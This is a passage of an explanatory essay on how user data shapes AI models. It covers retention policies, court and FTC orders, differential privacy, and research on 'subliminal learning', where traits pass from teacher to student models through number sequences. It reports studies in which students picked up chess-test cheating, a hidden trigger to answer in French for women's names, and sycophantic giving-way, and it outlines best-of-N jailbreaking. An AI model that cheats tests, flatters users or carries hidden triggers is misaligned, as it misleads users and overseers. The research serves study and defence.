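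The default strongly affects what a developer can learn. Suppose 5% of users would turn such a switch on if it started off, and 20% would turn it off if it started on (these figures are invented). An opt-in rule gives the developer 5% of conversations, and an opt-out rule gives it 80%, 16 times as many. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the developer can measure users' shared tastes four times as precisely under the opt-out rule. A user who opts out protects her own messages but hardly affects this precision.

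The setting also determines how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* give these rules for consumers:

| Conversation | Storage | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting on | up to 5 years, without direct identifiers | yes |
| Training setting off | 30 days as standard | no, apart from the exceptions below |
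| Flagged by safety systems | up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores | yes, for models that detect misuse |
| Rated by the user | up to 5 years | yes, where the law allows |
| Deleted by the user | up to 30 days after deletion | not in future training |

Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, whatever the user's settings. It also excludes the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies them into a chat.

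For an ordinary user, the most important exception is ratings. Suppose the French student uses Claude with training off. She presses thumbs-down because a proof skips a step, perhaps thinking that she is commenting on one reply, and Anthropic stores the whole conversation, including her remark about growing up in Brittany. The company separates it from her user ID and does not combine it with her other conversations, but may train on it.

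A small service gets too few voluntary ratings to detect weak preferences. If each of the solver's 4,000 users has 50 conversations a year and rates one in a hundred, the operator gets 2,000 ratings a year. Split evenly between confident and cautious proofs, these leave a chance error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the operator could detect a ten-point preference but not a one-point one. A large service can detect much weaker preferences. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, over a billion people use its models each week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single reply, the company would have a million ratings within a week.

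If a user turns off the setting that lets Anthropic train on her chats, the company stops using her old and new chats in later training. Chats already used remain in training runs that have started and in finished models, and the terms don't require Anthropic to retrain a model when a user withdraws permission.

The arrangement was still in place in mid-2026. Anthropic again promised consumers control over training in the 8 July entry of its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises company policies, reports that Anthropic can still re-identify flagged content that it has separated from a user, to enforce its rules. The summary is not a legal document, but it suggests that removing an identity from a record may not be permanent.

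### Logs that catch misuse

Some business customers had a stricter arrangement called *zero data retention*, in which the operator keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required these customers to let the company store prompts and answers for 30 days if they used its Mythos-class models. Anthropic considers these models unusually capable and therefore easier to misuse.

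Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A monitor that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect the series.

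This is a drawback of a strict memory limit, but a separate monitor can keep the memory and compare the logs while the solver starts every episode from the same saved state. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a record they can't alter lists every access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company also pledged not to train on this data.

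Many customers objected anyway. In November 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic began letting businesses keep the 30 days of data on their own servers. The company's automated systems still check for signs of attack and alert both sides, but Anthropic said it could not see the data. The solver's operator could copy this arrangement, with a university holding its students' logs and the company that designs the next version seeing only the alerts.

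### Staff who learn from the logs

Rules about training seldom restrict what employees learn by reading. Anthropic may use rated conversations to study how people behave, and it may keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics. For example, a designer might read 200 of the solver's rated conversations, notice that students give up on proofs that leave the definitions until the end, and write new training examples that put the definitions first. The students' behavior would then influence the next version, even though none of their words were used in training.

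Statistics can have the same effect without anyone reading a conversation. A chart showing that 70% of users stop after the tenth line identifies nobody, but a designer who sees it will probably shorten the proofs. A ban that covers only the data doesn't prevent this, because the designer passes on a conclusion rather than the data.

An operator could separate safety monitoring from the design of training material. Staff who read logs for safety could block an account or stop a release but could not propose changes to the training material, and the designers would work from tests that contain no user data. But designers need to hear about faults that only users notice, such as the Meta chatbot answering Hindi messages in English. As a compromise, staff could report faults to them on a form with 16 codes. Each report could then convey at most 4 bits, and fifty reports a year at most 200 bits.

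### The order to keep deleted chats

A court may also stop an operator from deleting user data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She wanted to know whether the chats users delete contain a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

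OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order suspended these deletions for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most use of the API. Willison (2025) noted with alarm that it also applied to temporary chats. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, whose messages OpenAI never stored.

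The order did not cause the chats to be used for training. OpenAI held them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and users' training settings stayed the same. In the formula for the solver's answer, the order changed neither the weights *w* nor the stored state *s*. It also did not restrict the use of ordinary logs, so it did not stop developers from using ratings, safety reviews and usage statistics as before.

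OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving new chats from accounts associated with 89 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

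By then the publishers were also asking for the conversations themselves. OpenAI says they demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025 and later 20 million. It fought the second demand, appealed to the district judge and, after the ruling, handed over chats from which it had tried to remove personal details. Removing such details reduces the risk to users but does not eliminate it, since the agent that Lermen and colleagues built apparently identified several scientists from redacted interviews.

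In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence. They claimed that the company had deleted billions of ChatGPT's replies in violation of the order (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, it denied violating the order and urged the court to reject the request (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

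*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the publishers' allegation that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit and used them to measure how far ChatGPT infringed copyright. The publishers also describe an internal project to stop the models from reproducing protected text. If they are right, staff learned from users' conversations how the product behaved and could act on it without training on them, a use that no training ban would cover.

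For the mathematics solver, the order means that the operator can keep a promise to delete logs only if the courts allow it. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. The French student would have the same protection only if the operator never stored her messages, but the operator would then also lose the records that reveal an attack spread across many requests.

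### Orders to delete models

Deleting data does not change a model already trained on it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deceptive business practices, has therefore ordered some companies to delete the models too.

The first of these two cases concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections to develop face recognition technology, and had sold some of that technology to businesses. Under the settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made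 without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

In March 2022, the FTC announced a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight and, according to the complaint, collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data and any models or algorithms built from it.

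Both orders apply to models that a company developed with the data "in whole or in part", so a company can't keep a model by arguing that the forbidden photos were only a tenth of its training data. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's terms, under which finished models stay as they are when a user withdraws permission.

The orders also don't stop a company from collecting new ratings with consent, reviewing new data for safety or publishing statistics about its customers. Engineers remember which methods worked and which faces the software confused, and they can use this knowledge to build a replacement from lawful data. In another case, in 2023, the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The order required Ring to delete models derived from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully, but it couldn't erase what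 the staff remembered.

Deletion is also harder when a company releases new versions often. If it releases one every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, and discovers after 30 days that it had no right to some of the data, the first version trained on that data may have up to 144 descendants. The company can restore the last version trained without the data only if it has kept that version and knows which data went into each of the others. If a successor was trained only on the forbidden model's outputs, it is also unclear whether "in part" includes those outputs.

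In December 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when an AI model is itself personal data. Under the opinion, a developer can call a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in the training data from the model or extract their data by asking it questions. Regulators should decide this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

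If a model fails this test and the developer had no lawful basis for the training, national authorities can impose fines, restrict the model's use or order changes. Where proportionate, they can also order the developer to erase the data or even the model. But if the developer makes the model anonymous before using it, the board considers that the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

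A developer in Europe could therefore keep an anonymous model even if it obtained the training data unlawfully, whereas the FTC's orders required Everalbum and WW to delete their models whether or not anyone could be identified from them. The American remedy goes further for a designer who wants a solver ignorant of people, because the European test covers only knowledge about identifiable individuals. A model that can't reproduce any user's words may still have learned which bad proofs people accept.

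### A limit on what one record can change

*Differential privacy* offers an alternative to banning training outright. It lets a developer learn from a collection of data but limits how much any single record can affect the result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Let *A* be a procedure that uses some randomness, such as training a model or computing an average. It is differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible outcomes,

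*P*[*A*(*D*) in *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*[*A*(*D′*) in *O*] + *δ*.

The number *ε* (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller value gives more protection. The failure term *δ* (delta), which developers set close to zero, allows for rare outcomes that break the first part of the bound.

Suppose *δ* is zero, and someone who already knows every record except one sees the outcome. The odds he gives to any claim about that last record can then rise or fall by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a claim he thought 50% likely can become at most 52.5% likely. The outcome gives at most *ε* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*ε* bits of evidence.

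Randomness can provide this protection in a survey. Suppose the solver's operator wants to know how many users read proofs to the end. Each user's computer tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, reports the true answer. If it lands tails, the computer reports yes or no with equal probability. A user who reads to the end reports yes with probability ¾, and one who doesn't reports yes with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so *ε* = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that a user reads to the end, because it may have been random.

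The operator can still estimate the share of users who read to the end. If the true share is 30%, about 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 40% of users will report yes, and the operator can reverse the calculation to recover the 30%. The estimate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points with 4,000 users and by about 0.1 with a million.

### Adding up a year of sessions

A budget for one session says little about someone who returns every day, because each use of her data reveals a little more. Suppose the solver updates itself after each daily session with *ε* = 0.1, and the student uses it for a year. By the simple rule of *composition*, the budgets add up:

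365 × 0.1 = 36.5.

The simple rule assumes that every update reveals as much as it possibly can and that all of them point towards the truth. In practice the random noise makes some outcomes misleading, so the losses partly cancel. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the *advanced* rule. For *k* uses and an extra failure term *δ′*, the total is

*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ′*)) + *kε*(*e*^*ε* − 1).

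With *k* = 365, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ′* = 0.00001, the first part is 0.1 × √(730 × 11.51) ≈ 9.2 and the second is 36.5 × 0.105 ≈ 3.8. The total is about 13.

That is much better than 36.5, but still weak protection. A budget of 13 allows up to 18.8 bits of evidence, and picking out one of 4,000 users takes only 12. Leaving aside the small failure term, an attacker's confidence in a guess about a secret could rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 99%. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but an operator who relies on the guarantee can't promise stronger protection.

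To keep the year's total at 2, the operator would have to reduce the daily budget to about 0.02, which usually takes five times as much noise. Alternatively, it could stop using a person's data once her budget for the year was used up. Starting a new budget every morning would make the published number look small without protecting her over the year. Jun Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in Apple's software in 2017. Each item a Mac sent to Apple had a budget of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day.

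### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. It was at the time the largest openly available language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy budget of *ε* ≤ 2.0 with *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ accounts for composition across all of its training.

The method changes the ordinary training step:

1. The software works out how each text in a batch would change the weights.
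2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no text can have an unusually large influence.
3. It adds the changes together and then adds random noise to the sum.
4. It updates the weights with the result, and an accounting method tracks how much of the budget the step has used.

Noise hides useful patterns as well as private ones. Developers can compensate with much larger batches, because the combined signal from many texts grows while the noise stays the same, but this takes more computing power. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google compared it with GPT-2 and with a Gemma 3 model of the same size, which was trained without noise and did clearly better. But VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation in a test where it received 50 tokens from a training document and had to produce the next 50.

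The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. If a fact appears in only one sequence, the model behaves almost as though the fact had not been in its training data. The guarantee does not prevent the model from learning a fact that appears in many sequences.

A person's writing usually fills more than one sequence. For two sequences the budget doubles to 4, and for five it is 10. The failure term grows faster still. Under the standard conversion for groups of records, it is

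*δ* × (*e*^(*nε*) − 1) / (*e*^*ε* − 1)

for *n* sequences. With VaultGemma's figures this comes to about 0.008 for 10 sequences and 0.46 for 12. At 13 it exceeds 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. More careful accounting of the noise would give a better result, but a writer with 10,000 words in the training data clearly has far less protection than one with a single page. Prolific writers, whom Claude also named most easily, therefore benefit least.

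Protecting one *user* means treating everything she wrote as a single record and limiting its combined influence on the model. Google acknowledged that this is the better choice when a developer can tell which texts belong to whom. It has used a per-device guarantee for the small models that predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard, with privacy budgets between about 1 and 14. The solver's operator could apply such a guarantee to each user account, as long as no student has several. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what other people write about a student.

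### Facts about people in general

Differential privacy can protect each individual while the model learns a great deal about users as a group. Suppose each of the 4,000 users marks confident proofs as acceptable or not, and the operator publishes the average with user-level protection at *ε* = 1. One person can change the average by at most 1/4,000, so the operator needs to add only about 0.035 percentage points of noise. If users accept confident proofs ten points more often than cautious ones, the difference will be obvious in the published figures. Those figures would be much the same if any one user had never taken part.

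Dwork and her colleagues designed differential privacy so that researchers could study a population without harming the people who contribute their data. It works as intended for a hospital studying a disease. It does not address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because a solver can mislead a new reader by knowing what most readers overlook, and differential privacy still lets it learn that.

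The definition does limit what all the records together can convey, but the limit is loose for a large group. When *δ* is zero, replacing all *n* records changes the odds by a factor of at most *e*^(*nε*), or 1.44*nε* bits. If the solver learned only from five auditors, with *ε* = 0.1 for each, the limit would be about 0.7 bits, so the solver could learn almost nothing about how they judge. With 4,000 users and the same *ε*, the limit is about 577 bits, more than enough to describe many common blind spots.

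An operator could instead choose *ε* to limit the total. To keep the total for 4,000 users to 10 bits, it would need a budget of about 0.0017 per user. The noise in the average rating would then be about 20 percentage points, enough to hide the ten-point preference for confident proofs. The ratings would also be nearly useless for finding out which explanations students understand, so the operator might as well ban training on them.

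## Traits passed between models through number sequences

Suppose the operator bans all training on user data and has the current solver write a million proofs to train the next version. The current version was trained before the ban and learned from users' ratings that a confident tone wins approval. If it writes its proofs in prose, the next version will copy the tone. Editors could remove the tone, but the next version might still pick up the habit, because a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait.

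Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. The model that writes the data is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*.

### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with small open models. It works as follows:

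1. The teacher receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. It continues lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers collect 10,000 valid replies.
4. The student, a copy of the original model without the prompt about cats, trains on these replies.
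5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

A model from the Qwen family named wolves in 8.9% of replies before training. After training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite animal was the wolf, it named them in up to 50.4% of replies when its system prompt in training and testing was the usual one, which introduces it as Qwen, and in up to 97.9% when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT. Training on numbers might change what a model writes about animals regardless of the teacher's trait, so many of the later experiments include a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

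According to Nief and colleagues, the original team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, report that it also occurs when the teacher writes program code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect did not occur when the two models had different base models, for example when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

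### Why training on numbers changes other answers

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. To illustrate it, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its tendency to write even numbers is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to name cats is *a*.

Training the teacher to name cats raises *a* to 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write even numbers to 0.1. The student trains only on the numbers. A change in either weight could produce them, so training raises both equally until they add up to 0.1. The student ends with *a* = *b* = 0.05, so it has half the teacher's tendency to name cats.

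If the student comes from a different base model, its tendency to name cats might instead be *a* − *b*. Training on the same numbers again gives 0.05 for both weights, but the tendency stays at zero.

The general argument uses the same idea. Let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each weight does. On the student's training inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

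*d* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if *Jd* is zero, at right angles to it. If the teacher's change was a small training step that reduced its errors on some task, the student's step also reduces errors on that task or leaves them unchanged, whatever the inputs are about.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a demonstration of this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra ones with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognises digits well above chance.

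The theorem applies only to small training steps and to models with the same starting weights, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. It therefore can't predict how strongly the next version would pick up the old solver's traits.

### What carries the trait

Researchers disagree about which numbers carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the main explanations. One is that models link some numbers to particular words, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Another is that the trait is carried by *divergence tokens*, the few places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. A preference for owls changes how likely the teacher is to write a given sequence, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens in each sequence account for about 67% of that change.

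Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that a prompt about cats works largely like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the trait almost stopped passing to the student. Prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced vectors that did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not pick up a preference for those animals.

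This may also explain why transfer fails between different base models, since each represents concepts in its own way. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that the trait depends on features of the weights that have no meaning of their own.

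The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Transfer was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights directly. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had always seen the opening line "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" during training. When tested without that line, it named wolves only 12.9% of the time.

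Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not essential. To test whether the order of the numbers matters, they counted how often the teacher began its replies with each number, then filled new sequences with random draws that matched these frequencies. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers between replies had removed most of the effect.

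### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer more complicated traits. Three of the study's four authors were on the original team.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 95.2% correct | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
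| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5% of such prompts | 23.5% | 0.0% with men's names |
| Cheating in a chess test | almost every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

For the letter-counting test, the student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after the researchers removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. For the other two tests, it trained on number sequences. In the chess test, students of teachers without the cheating trait cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone did not cause the cheating.

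The French experiment is the most relevant to knowledge of people, because the student learned to treat one group of users differently from another. Its training data contained no names or French words, yet it also answered in French to 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had never trained on. The models of Williams and colleagues similarly learned to manipulate only gullible users. Such behavior might therefore pass to a successor that had never interacted with users, although Dubiński and colleagues tested only a harmless version.

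Transfer was much weaker when the student received only the teacher's text, without the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. The student received both for the main French result and the chess test. A student trained on number sequences alone answered in French to at most 17.0% of the prompts with women's names, even with 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

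### Flattery

At least three studies have tested whether a habit of flattering or agreeing with people passes between models. In *Subliminal Corruption*, the closest of these to the original experiment, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements and had it write lists of 20 random numbers. The student was another copy, first trained to correct users. After training on about 250 lists, it agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, a rise of more than 50 percentage points.

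This is weak evidence about current systems. GPT-2 is small and old, and the answers were scored by a program that compares texts for similarity, which is a crude way to tell agreement from disagreement. Further training of any kind may also have weakened the effect of the student's earlier training to correct people.

Madl used a newer model, Gemma-3-1B, and measured how much more often it agreed with false claims than with true ones, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" would not count. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities, excluding words of agreement and correction, and still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. However, the training prompts contained factual claims like those in the test, so the data were related to the habit of agreeing with false claims.

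*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the data that developers used to train OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. For half of the data, the developers paired good answers from a large Qwen model with poor ones from a much smaller Qwen model, and trained OLMo to prefer the good ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

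OLMo also learned to give up correct answers under pressure. It gave up 12% of them before training and 32% after training on the full set of pairs. Training on only the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and swapping the labels, so that OLMo learned to prefer the small model's answers, gave 0.6%. Yet only 11 examples in the whole collection had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving way.

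These pairs were ordinary text rather than number sequences, but the result matters more for a company that trains one version on another's answers. A solver that learned this habit might withdraw a correct proof because the French student asked whether it was sure. Copying only the good answers caused less than half of the increase, so how developers use a predecessor's answers affects how much of the habit the new version learns.

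### Facts about users

None of these experiments tried to pass on a fact about an individual, such as a birthday. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) comes closest. It shows that, under mild assumptions and with unlimited data, no other prompt predicts a teacher's replies as well as its own system prompt. In principle, then, the hidden prompt could be identified from the numbers.

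They also built a method to recover the prompt. It first searches for a list of numbers that, used in place of a prompt, makes the model predict the training data well. It then asks the model to put this list into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

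If the old solver wrote its million proofs with a user's notes in its system prompt, such as "Female, born 12 March 2004, La Rochelle", then by the same argument the proofs could contain traces of those notes. Recovering a date is much harder than recovering a general liking for cats, and nobody has shown that a student would learn the date in this case. But the operator can easily avoid the risk by clearing the stored state before the old version writes any training material.

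### Filters and tests

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that discarding the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for transfer reduced it substantially in only some cases. Ignoring the divergence tokens during training worked best, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with one that has a different trait. The solver's operator might have such a teacher if it kept a version from before the ratings. But it could then have the older version write the proofs instead, unless that version is much worse at mathematics.

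*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, among 30 traits measured, similar ones passed in clusters, so testing a student for flattery alone could miss a related habit. Finding no trait in one student also doesn't show that the data are harmless. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from some data that had not affected the student, and the trait then passed when they changed how they trained the student.

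### What a ban would have to cover

A rule against training on user data would not cover the million proofs, because the old version wrote them with no user present. To keep the influence of past ratings out, the rule would have to follow the models as well as the data. It would apply to every model that had trained on user data, and to everything that such a model contributes to a successor:

- its weights, if the developers continue training from them instead of starting again;
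- the text it writes and the probabilities it supplies;
- its choices, if it grades answers or selects examples.

An old version can pass on traits by selecting training data for a new one, even if it writes none of that data. Hu and colleagues examined a method that selects the examples in existing preference data that best fit a hidden prompt, and could recover the prompt from the selected examples. The rule would also have to cover later generations, since a third version could learn from the second what the second had learned from the first. An operator can enforce this only if it records which models helped make each version.

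### Starting from different weights

The developers could also give the next version a *fresh initialisation*, which means training it from new random weights. Starting both versions from the same general language model would not count. With a fresh initialisation, the original theorem would no longer apply, and the failure of transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen suggests that little would pass. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer in letter counting, where a Nemotron model scored 9.8% before training on a Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% afterwards.

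Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with Pythia models that shared different parts of their training history. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
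| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Using different starting weights therefore removed most of the effect, but in one run where the models shared nothing, the gain was still 61.1 points. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a developer might notice the damage and discard the student. The researchers had to train two of the models themselves because published models that supposedly had different starting weights actually had the same ones.

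Other ways of training make a fresh start less effective. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, those that shared the teacher's history had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Madl found that a preference for a single word passed just as well between separately trained models, apparently because they learn similar relations between words. OLMo also learned to give way by training on Qwen's answers. The solver's developers should therefore make a fresh start and also never train the new version on probabilities or preference pairs from the old one.

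### Proofs that software can check

None of the experiments above used formal proofs, so this paragraph extrapolates from the results with numbers. A proof checker ensures that each step is valid, but it accepts any valid proof. The old solver may tend to use certain lemmas or put cases in a certain order, and these choices could pass on a trait as the numbers did. A list of ten three-digit numbers can hold about 10 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 100 bits, so 10,000 lists can hold about a million bits. If each formal proof contains 20 free choices between two equally good steps, a million proofs can hold 20 million bits.

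Putting the proofs in a standard form would reduce this. A program could rename the variables by a fixed rule, put independent steps in a fixed order and replace each routine calculation with the same command. Reordering alone would not be enough, because in the Pythia models the frequencies of the numbers carried much of the trait, and the frequencies of lemmas might do the same. If each proof still left one free choice between two options, a million proofs could carry up to a million bits. Nothing suggests that a student would learn that much, but standardisation can't guarantee that nothing gets through.

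The developers could get a stronger guarantee by not using the old proofs. They could give the new version a fixed list of theorems, let it search for its own proofs and reward it only when the checker accepts one. The old version would then contribute nothing, but training would take more computing time because the new version would have to rediscover proofs the old one had already found. If the developers left out theorems that the old version had failed to prove, the new version would receive at most one bit of information per theorem from the old one.

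The prose explanations for students would still need a source. If the old version wrote them, they would visibly carry its tone and might also carry other, hidden habits. Textbooks would be safer. Textbook writers also know a great deal about readers, but they did not learn it from the solver's 4,000 users.
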